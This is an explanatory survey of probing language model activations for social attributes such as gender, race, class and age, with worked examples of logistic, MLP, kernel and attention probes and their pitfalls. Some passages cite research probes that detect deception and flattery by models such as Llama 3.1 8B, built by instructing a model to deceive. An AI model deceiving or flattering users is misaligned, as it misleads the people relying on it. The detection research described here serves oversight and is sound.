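# Linear and non-linear probes for detecting social attributes in language model representations

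## Activations, probes and social attributes

A language model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the input. Early probes tested for grammar, but more recent ones also test for social attributes, which are demographic or social properties of a person, such as gender, age, race, dialect, education or class. The interest is partly practical, because a chatbot's representation of its user as a woman, or as poor, could change its advice on salaries or careers even if the answer never mentions the user's gender or finances. Researchers disagree about how much a successful probe proves, since it may detect only the wording of the text, or information that the model never uses.

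### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that transforms each token's list separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, explain, neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector for the token, which researchers call the residual stream:

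vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at a given layer. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and 2,880 numbers in each activation. Each layer adds to the previous layer's activation, so information from an early layer can remain after the model has stopped using it, and a probe can still detect it.

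### One message, from sentence to prediction

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote 2,500 synthetic messages in which a user explicitly states their gender, race and class. One message includes the words "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". GPT-OSS computes about 1.2 million residual-stream values across its layers for the roughly 17 tokens in that fragment. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti kept only the activation of each message's last token at each layer. GPT-OSS processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can include information from the whole message.

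They then paired each saved activation with its label, "woman" in this example, and trained a logistic regression, the most common linear probe. It multiplies each of the 2,880 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels as well as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained one probe per attribute per layer, 72 in total for GPT-OSS, and picked the best layer by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. Given the activation from the message above, a trained gender probe might return a probability of 0.97 for "woman". Any probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "woman".

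The message mentions the neighbor because a class probe that merely responded to the word "rich" would get it wrong. Success on such messages is still a modest achievement, since a text search for "I'm a woman" would also find the answer. The probes are more interesting when researchers apply them to messages that disclose none of these attributes.

Instead of using only the last token, Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, averaged the activations of all tokens (mean pooling). They had GPT-4 rewrite office requests in two styles, one with hedges, tag questions and "we", the other direct, and trained probes to tell the styles apart inside Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta. Accuracy was at chance on the initial token vectors, 0.962 after the first layer and 0.988 at its peak in layer 5. The chance-level result is odd, because an average of token vectors still reflects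 which words occur, and the two styles use different words. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes probes trained after adding a sentence that begins "I think" and leads up to the user's attribute. This sentence may lead the model to infer an attribute that it would not otherwise have inferred.

### Whose gender, whose race?

Studies use the word "gender" for four different things: the gender of the user, of the text's author, of a person mentioned in the text, and the gender the model attributes to the user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to shorten a letter that his manager, a woman, wrote about an applicant named Emily. Emily is probably a woman, and the model may treat the user as a woman too because of the letter's tone. A probe for one of these four attributes need not work for another.

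In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) probed for user attributes that real people had reported about themselves. Work on reviews and social media posts concerns the person who wrote the text. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied people mentioned in the text, measuring how models represent the gender of a first name when an occupation appears near it.

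The model's own guess about the user is the hardest of the four to pin down, because it can exist even when the text contains no evidence for it. *DAIQ* (2025) audits whether models attribute gender or race to people whose questions contain no demographic information. A probe with only two possible answers cannot represent "unknown", so the probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* had an extra class for "no information".

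### Where the labels come from

Every probe needs examples with known answers, and each source of answers has its own way of misleading.

Self-report is the most direct source of labels for social attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues used two collections of conversations, one of which, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, since a probe could otherwise learn to recognize individuals. They also excluded people who gave no answer or chose "Other" from the probe data. Even a correct label does not guarantee that the text contains evidence of the attribute, so when a probe fails on someone's request for a recipe, the model may have failed to pick up a cue or the request may have contained none.

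Names are statistical proxies for gender or race, so they are less informative about a particular person than about a population. Researchers also tend to choose names with clear associations. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. A probe that works on those names may do worse on the full range of names people have. Pronouns are more explicit, but "I" has no gender in English, so a gendered pronoun usually refers to someone mentioned in the text, not the writer. The probe may also be responding to the word itself.

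Dialect is an even looser stand-in for race. Tonneau and colleagues used African American Vernacular English as a cue for race while noting that not all its speakers are Black and that not all Black people speak it. Across 14.8 million prompts, they measured how names, dialect, earlier conversations and plain statements of identity changed a model's advice. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the changes for one group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The advice therefore depended more on how the prompt signaled race than on which race it signaled. The study measured answers rather than activations, but its results give little reason to expect that a probe trained on names measures the same thing as one trained on dialect. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues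 compare six cues in seven models and also object to studies that rely on a single cue.

The easiest labels to obtain come from role-play. A researcher instructs a model to write as, say, an elderly user, and uses that instruction as the label. The label therefore reflects what the model was told to imitate, and the imitation may be far more stereotyped than what an elderly person would type.

### What a score means

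Four measures recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe labels correctly.
- The majority baseline is the accuracy of always answering with the most common class.
- AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- PR-AUC summarizes the trade-off between precision (how many of the probe's positive calls are right) and recall (how many of the true positives it catches), and its chance level equals the share of positive cases.

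If 880 of 1,000 people belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 88% accuracy without using the activations. A probe with 90% accuracy classifies 20 more people correctly. It could reach that accuracy by identifying 20 of the 120 people in the smaller class and mislabeling no one in the larger class, or by identifying 60 and mislabeling 40 people in the larger class. Chance-level PR-AUC is 0.12 if the smaller class counts as positive and 0.88 if the larger one does, so a PR-AUC means little unless the positive class is known.

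This is a live problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess the attributes of PRISM users from their conversations. On ethnicity it scored 68.4, which sounds respectable until one sees the majority baseline of 73.2. On education it scored 33.0 against 59.7. (The measure was micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each person gets exactly one answer.)

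A probe that beats the majority baseline may only be picking up information available from the text itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning and proposes comparing it with a floor, the score that simple inputs already reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. A floor based on the text alone, without the language model, is a wording floor. A score of 0.6 covers about 6% of the headroom if the floor is 0.58 and the ceiling is 0.90, but about 91% if the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.65.

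### Decodable, encoded, used

There are three questions about a social attribute, and evidence on one rarely settles another. The first is whether the attribute is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on held-out data better than a stated baseline. The second is how the model encodes it. The third is whether the model uses it, meaning that the information contributes to the output when nobody is intervening.

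A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. A non-linear probe, often a small MLP, can also detect curved relationships and combinations of activations that a weighted sum cannot capture. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the attribute may have a complicated encoding, but Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may instead have computed the attribute from other features.

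To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes part of them, such as the component along a probe's direction. Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another.

Van Koevering and Field's experiment shows why researchers need to test separately whether an attribute can be decoded and whether the model uses it. They added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. A probe on Llama recovered the gender of the name with an accuracy of up to 0.717, well above chance, but the name did not significantly affect the complexity of the replies. Writing style was easier to decode and did affect complexity. The comparison is limited because the probes ran on Llama, while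 the replies probably came from GPT-4. The paper attributes its results to GPT-4 unless it says otherwise, and it names no other model for the test of replies.

### From diagnostic classifiers to SocioProbe

Probes, also known as diagnostic classifiers, became popular in language research between about 2015 and 2018. Researchers used them to test whether they could recover parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Criticism soon followed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed how to check whether a probe was just good at learning arbitrary labels, and by 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues were removing the information a probe had decoded to see whether the model's behavior changed.

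Researchers were late to probe for social attributes. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier work that assessed what pre-trained models encode about them. They probed for writers' gender and age in reviews from the site Trustpilot, and for gender in posts from Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy. For age, they excluded everyone between 35 and 45, which removed the hardest cases. The models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, transformers trained to analyze text rather than to chat. The probe was a non-linear, two-layer neural network applied to mean-pooled activations, so its scores don't show whether a linear probe would have been enough. As a check, they also measured how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and the two methods broadly agreed.

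Results depended heavily on the kind of text. With RoBERTa large, the gender probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.68 on Facebook posts by public figures but 57.32 on posts by members of Congress, whose style is more formal. The lower score is hard to interpret because Lauscher and colleagues don't say how they averaged F1 across the two genders. Three quarters of the congressional posts came from men, so always answering "man" would score about 43 if both genders were weighted equally and about 64 if they were weighted by size.

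DeBERTa did better than other models on a grammar task, but not on gender and age. Higher layers tended to give better scores for these attributes, but the differences were small and one DeBERTa version often showed the reverse, so the information had no clear location in the model. Further training on tasks such as sentiment analysis did not improve the scores and sometimes removed part of this information.

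Average F1 rose with more pre-training text, by 2.61, 1.98 and 0.30 points as the text grew in tenfold steps from 1 million to 1 billion words, and by another 8.56 points with the original RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion. Lauscher and colleagues read this as a sign that models need very large amounts of data to learn about social attributes. But the last gain may also reflect the type of text. The smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training data also included news and web pages, which may be closer to the reviews and posts in the test.

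The task is still hard with newer models. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with real conversations. Their best macro F1 scores, which weight every class equally, were around 40 with all classes included and around 70 with two balanced classes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used synthetic users who state their gender, race and class, and report an AUC-ROC above 0.98 for their three larger models. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from what the users wrote.

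## How a linear probe works and what its success shows

Both of those results come from linear probes, which are simple enough to calculate by hand. Doing so shows how two probes for the same attribute can point in different directions, and why a perfect score on the training texts proves nothing by itself.

### The logistic probe

Write h for an activation, d for the number of values in it, w for a logistic probe's d weights and b for its constant. The probe's score is w·h + b, the weighted sum plus the constant, and its probability is

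p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Activations with a score of 0 form a flat boundary between the two predictions, and w, which researchers call the probe's direction, is perpendicular to that boundary.

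Training searches for the weights and constant that minimize this loss:

loss = average of −log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy. For a single text, it is 0.13 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if that probability is 0.12. The second term, L2 regularization, is the sum of the squared weights times a strength λ that the researcher chooses. It matters most when a boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling every weight then moves all the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the cross-entropy, so without this term the weights would grow without limit.

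Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried four values of λ between 0.001 and 1 on a held-out tenth of their data and chose 0.01. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a λ of 10 for probes that detect deception, flattery and high-stakes requests in Llama 3.1 8B. The two values are not comparable, because the effect of λ depends on how researchers scale the activations and on whether their software sums or averages the loss.

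A probe for more than two classes has a separate set of weights and a separate constant for each class. It computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. The age probe in *Reading Between the Prompts* has five classes: child, teenager, adult, older adult and "no information". Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 values, so the probe has 4,096 weights and one constant per class, or 5 × 4,097 = 20,485 trainable numbers.

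### A probe built from two averages

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two values, and three women and three men have written six texts. Each group wrote one informal, one neutral and one formal text. Gender sets the first value to +1 for women and −1 for men. Formality then shifts both values by −2 for informal texts, 0 for neutral texts and +2 for formal texts.

| Writer and style | Activation | Mean-difference score, direction (2, 0) | Logistic score, w = (2, −2) |
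|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| Woman, neutral | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Woman, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| Man, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −2 |
| Man, neutral | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Man, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −2 |

The simplest linear probe subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Here the women's average is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), and a positive score means "woman". This mean-difference probe classifies four texts correctly but misclassifies the informal woman's text as a man's and the formal man's text as a woman's.

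A logistic probe with w = (2, −2) and b = 0 classifies all six correctly, because its second weight cancels the effect of formality. Its cross-entropy is 0.13. Doubling the weights to (4, −4) would cut the cross-entropy to 0.02, but with λ = 0.01 the penalty would rise from 0.08 to 0.32 and the total loss from 0.21 to 0.34. The best weights for this λ are about (2.4, −2.2).

The logistic probe classifies better, but its direction describes less accurately how this model encodes gender. Gender affects only the first value, and the step from the average man to the average woman is (2, 0). Adding (2, −2) to an activation would make it more typical of women and also less formal. Interpreting weights one at a time can also be misleading, because the second value gets a large weight although gender doesn't affect it.

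Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this geometry to argue for using mean differences. For cases where the test data resemble the training data, they corrected the mean difference by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. This correction gives linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. They proved that it gives the same direction as logistic regression when data are unlimited and both groups have the same covariance. In the example, adding a little random noise gives the matrix an inverse, and the correction then turns (2, 0) almost exactly toward (1, −1).

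They then tested which direction had more effect in Llama 2 models. They trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model rates the false statements as true as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

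Newer results are mixed. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and high-stakes requests, with logistic regression better for detection and the mean difference better for steering. For flattery the order reversed, and the best steering came from a logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight. This may reflect the data more than the method, since flattering and candid replies differed mostly in their last word, and averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference. They measured steering by the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about a transcript, which often shifted even when steering hardly changed the text the model wrote. Neither study tested a social attribute, so they don't settle which of the two directions to use for gender or class.

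The choice of fitting method often matters less for classification alone. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which also fits a flat boundary, separated true from false statements most accurately, while mean-difference probes did reasonably well.

### Choosing the layer and the token

A researcher can train a probe at every layer and on any token, and must then choose which result to report. If the researcher uses the same texts to choose the best probe and to measure its accuracy, the score will be too high. Suppose an attribute is absent from the activations, and the researcher tests probes at 32 layers on the same 100 texts, half from each class. Each probe should get about 50% right, give or take 5 points, but the best of 32 independent scores would average about 60%. Real scores are not independent, because neighboring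 layers share much of their content, so the inflation is smaller but still present.

The remedy is to choose the layer using one part of the data and test the probe on another. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers by cross-validation within the training set, keeping the two members of each matched pair together, and evaluated the probes on separate datasets. Of 32 layers, layer 12 was best for deception, layer 19 for flattery and layer 20 for high-stakes requests. *Reading Between the Prompts* averages results over the last five layers instead of choosing one.

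The layer where Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes worked best varied widely between models. It was layer 20 of 40 in the French Magistral 24B, layer 33 of 40 in the Chinese Qwen3 14B, and layer 13 of 16 in the small American OLMo2-1B. The headline AUC-ROC scores appear to come from the same cross-validation that selected these layers, which would bias them upward. The bias must be tiny with scores around 0.99, but it would matter much more for real users, whose attributes probes barely detect.

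Whether it is better to probe the last token or an average over all tokens depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled logistic probe detected high-stakes requests in real conversations with an AUC-ROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the last-token version, and in this task the whole conversation matters. Last-token probes did better at detecting flattery. A remark about a pension halfway through a long message may affect the average more than the last token, but it may affect the last token more if the model carries the information forward.

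A probe's input should exclude tokens that state the label. To create examples of deception, Bajwa and Poesio told the model in its instructions that it was honest or deceptive, and they excluded those instructions from the probe's input because they contained the label. The same problem arises when researchers instruct a model to play an elderly user. But excluding the instruction doesn't remove all of its influence, because attention can copy information from it into the activations of later tokens.

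### Attributes as directions

The usual justification for linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If that difference is a gender direction, adding it to the vectors for other words should change their gender too. Such regularities were less consistent than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

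The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features linearly, is false. Researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, is very hard to refute because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore propose making the claim about one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. A feature is linearly represented there if some weighted sum of the layer's activations, plus a constant, predicts it with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. Meeting this definition does not show that the model uses the feature.

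Under this definition, we can't say in general whether language models represent gender linearly. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of gender examined word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another examined bias in sentences about a nurse. The choice of labels also matters. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Low accuracy on a social attribute could similarly mean that the model encodes a related distinction that the researcher did not think to label.

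A direction has practical advantages over a black-box classifier that returns only a label, such as a second language model that guesses the writer's gender.

- **Inspection:** researchers can score every token in a text and see where the attribute's score rises. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that does this.
- **Comparison:** researchers can measure the angle between directions from different datasets, layers or attributes. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in Llama 2 13B was almost perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" inserted, which suggests that at least one of them was tracking something other than truth.
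- **Steering:** researchers can use the direction v as the vector they add, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with their gender, race and class directions.

However, the angle between two directions does not reliably show whether they describe different attributes. In the two-value example, the mean-difference and logistic directions are 45 degrees apart even though they describe the same attribute in the same six texts.

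### Why a linear probe can fit any labels

Researchers often prefer linear probes because such a simple classifier seems unlikely to find a pattern that isn't there. In high dimensions that confidence is misplaced. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted how many ways of labeling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. For m points in n dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives it, is

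2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. A probe's constant frees the boundary from the origin and has the same effect as one extra dimension, so n = d + 1. The points must be in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three on a line.

With two values per activation, n is 3. For three points, the formula gives 8, which is every possible labeling. For four points, it gives 14 of the 16 possible labelings. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labelings a linear probe can't produce are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

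*Reading Between the Prompts* trained its probes on between 442 and 1,282 short introductions, depending on the attribute. With 442 texts and activations of 4,096 values, as in Llama 3.1 8B, n is 4,097. This is far more than 442, so the sum includes every term and the formula gives 2^442, which is the number of possible labelings. A linear probe could therefore fit the users' true ages perfectly, and could fit labels from a coin toss just as well. Half of all labelings would still be separable with 8,194 texts, which is twice n. The share drops sharply around that point, from about 98% with 8,000 texts to about 1% with 8,400.

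A linear probe may not be able to fit every possible labeling of real activations. Introductions written from the same template produce similar activations, and no boundary can separate exact duplicates. Regularization also rules out the very large weights that some labelings would need. But overfitting does happen in practice. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) found that even linear probes can be too complex for some language tasks.

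A probe can fit arbitrary labels by memorizing them, so researchers test it on texts held out from training. A probe that has memorized labels assigned by coin toss will be right about half the time on new texts. The 100% accuracy in *Reading Between the Prompts* came from cross-validation, so memorization cannot explain it. Researchers can also train probes on random control labels to measure how much the probes can memorize.

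Held-out testing cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test texts. If every teenager's introduction contains "16-year-old" or a similar phrase, a probe that responds only to those words will pass. A different test set can produce a much lower score. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had a perfect AUC-ROC on held-out examples of the kind they had trained on, but on a set of role-playing scenarios the best score was 0.706. Every probe for high-stakes requests also scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on synthetic requests.

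### Random networks pass the test too

A probe may generalize to new texts and still reveal little about what a model has learned. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) notes that networks with random weights were already strong baselines for sentiment analysis and other language tasks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why and proposes three further tests.

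Their argument starts from a network that computes many random functions of its input. A linear probe can weight and add these functions to approximate almost any target that varies smoothly enough with the input. The expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of functions, much as an average becomes more precise with a larger sample. With enough functions, the probe succeeds even though the network has learned nothing. The number needed depends on how complicated the target is.

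A probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of representation, which the tests by Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish. In a "linear world model", as they define it, the attributes account for most of the variation in the activations. In a "kernel machine", a weighted sum of the activations can still recover each attribute, but most of the variation is unrelated to the attributes.

**Reverse predictivity** measures how well attributes predict activations, the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. Its R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the attributes explain. Suppose all 4,096 values in an activation vary independently and by the same amount, and one of them is the attribute. An ordinary probe would predict the attribute perfectly, but reverse R² would be 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

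Reverse R² also has a ceiling, because r independent attributes cannot explain more of the variance in activations than the top r principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For a single yes-or-no attribute, such as a binary gender label, the ceiling is the share of variance along the first component. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report results as a fraction of this ceiling.

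**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the attributes line up with those leading components. It is the average share of variance in each of the top r components, after rescaling them to equal variance, that a linear function of the attributes explains.

**Transfer** means training a probe under one condition and testing it under another. A direction that represents the attribute itself should still predict the attribute when the style or setting changes.

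Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation with a known answer. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, converted each pair into 256 random waves, and fed the waves to a small neural network. One version had random weights. Two others learned to make the original pair recoverable by a linear readout, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they trained the probe on pairs near the center of the range and tested it on pairs farther out. The largest networks, with 1,024 output values, gave these results:

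| Measure | Trained with weight decay | Trained without weight decay | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse predictivity, R² | 0.99 | 0.78 | about 0.2 |
| Spectral concentration | 1.00 | close to 1 | 0.71 |
| Transfer, R² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe does not distinguish the networks, and it was already nearly perfect on the random network at a width of about 100. Reverse predictivity separates them clearly. In the network with weight decay, the top two components contained 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in the random one. Weight decay probably helps because reading a number from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty favors directions with more variance. Spectral concentration and transfer separate the networks less well at this size than at smaller widths.

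All the experiments on real models used vision models, not language models. In one, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes in two visual styles and trained probes to predict the positions of people and animals from the activations of Meta's image model DINOv3. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained model. On an untrained copy they reached 0.33, or 0.66 when the probe's regularization was better tuned. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one, which in one of the two styles was 35% and 5% of the ceiling. When probes trained on one style were tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Training had clearly added structure, but the result was not close to a linear world model.

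Results were similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes per face. The image models DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of the ceiling, and untrained versions reached 7–11%.

The new tests could also mislead on simpler images. On dSprites, a dataset of plain shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09, while its untrained copy had 0.61. A random network's representations stay close to the pixels, and in such images the shape's position and size account for much of the variation in pixels. A high score therefore does not prove that a model has learned the attributes. A low score is also ambiguous, because the attribute may lie along a curve, or along a direction that has little variance but still affects the output. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models did better on the ordinary probe but had lower reverse R².

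Kutluozen and colleagues write that the tests apply unchanged to language models, but they did not test whether a language model's variance is organized around gender, age or class. An untrained copy of the model would be an informative baseline for the studies of explicit statements. Even random token vectors differ between "woman" and "man", and random attention would pass some of that difference on to the last token, so an untrained transformer might do surprisingly well on "I'm a woman". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list no such baseline among their robustness checks. They did test whether their probes transfer to messages that only imply an attribute, for instance by mentioning that the user is a father, and that test would be harder to pass with a random network.

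## How non-linear probes work and how their capacity is checked

A linear probe can fail even when the activations determine an attribute. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot about a colleague, and the model's activations have only two values. The first is +1 if the user is a woman and −1 if the user is a man. The second is +1 if the colleague has the same gender as the user and −1 otherwise. Together the two values give the colleague's gender, but no weighted sum of them separates female colleagues from male ones. A non-linear probe can separate them, but it may also compute things that the language model did not.

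### Four clusters and two hidden units

| User | Colleague | Activation | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Man | Woman | (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Woman | Man | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Man | Man | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Real activations would scatter around these four points, forming four clusters. The centers of the two clusters with female colleagues are exact opposites, so when a linear probe scores them, the weighted sums cancel and the two scores add up to 2b, where b is the probe's constant. The same is true of the two clusters with male colleagues. A perfect probe would need 2b to be positive for the women and negative for the men, which is impossible. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or") because the label depends on whether two yes-or-no values differ. The best flat boundary gets three of the four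 clusters right. Logistic regression does even worse if the clusters are equally large, because its loss is lowest when every weight is zero and every text gets a probability of 0.5.

The most common non-linear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer. For two classes, its score is

score = a·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

Each row of the matrix W, with its constant from c, defines a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. ReLU replaces negative results with 0, and the vector a gives the weights for adding the results together. Without ReLU, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the probe would be linear. The MLP in the table has two hidden units, ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), and its score is their sum minus 1. It classifies every text correctly as long as h₁ and h₂ are each within 0.5 of their values at the center of the text's cluster.

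On Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 4.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 4,097 for a logistic probe. The MLP's result also depends on its random initial weights, so careful researchers train it several times.

### Kernels, trees and attention

A kernel probe compares a new activation with the training activations:

score = Σ αᵢ K(hᵢ, h) + b

K measures similarity, and training sets a weight αᵢ for each training text. A common choice is the radial basis function, K(hᵢ, h) = exp(−γ‖hᵢ − h‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. Suppose there is one training text at each center above, with a weight of +1 for female colleagues and −1 for male ones, and γ = 0.5. The score is then about +0.75 at the centers for female colleagues and −0.75 at those for male colleagues, so all four scores have the correct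 sign.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single values, such as "is the first value above 0?", and two levels of questions solve the XOR example. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees:

new score = old score + η × new tree

In gradient boosting, each new tree learns to predict the remaining errors, and the learning rate η limits how much the tree contributes. Garg uses ridge regression (a linear method), MLPs and gradient boosting to estimate how predictable a target is. Trees are at a disadvantage when an attribute lies along a direction that involves thousands of values, because each question in a tree uses only one of them.

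An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It computes a weight for each token t from a trained vector q, then averages the activations with those weights:

weight of token t = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ), where the sum runs over all tokens s

If 10 of a message's 200 tokens concern a pension, mean pooling gives them 5% of the total weight. An attention probe gives them 89% if q·h is 5 for those tokens and 0 for the others. The probe is non-linear even with a linear classifier at the end, because the weights depend on the activations. Bajwa and Poesio's token-weighting probe for flattery was of this kind.

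### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, suppose a researcher trains a large MLP on a million labeled messages but gives it only the initial token vectors, before the model's first layer. The probe itself could learn that "pension" and "grandson" together suggest an older user. Its accuracy might be high even though the language model had contributed little more than a list of the words.

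To measure this capacity, they trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random tag and using that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. The standard linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, so its selectivity is 26.0 points.

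| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. This shows that it could have memorized most of the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. The usual remedy is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, but it did not reliably help.

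The errors suggest how the extra capacity can mislead. The MLP often mislabeled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined separate signs of a plural and of a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often but was worse at telling adjectives from nouns. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one, scored 89.0%. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

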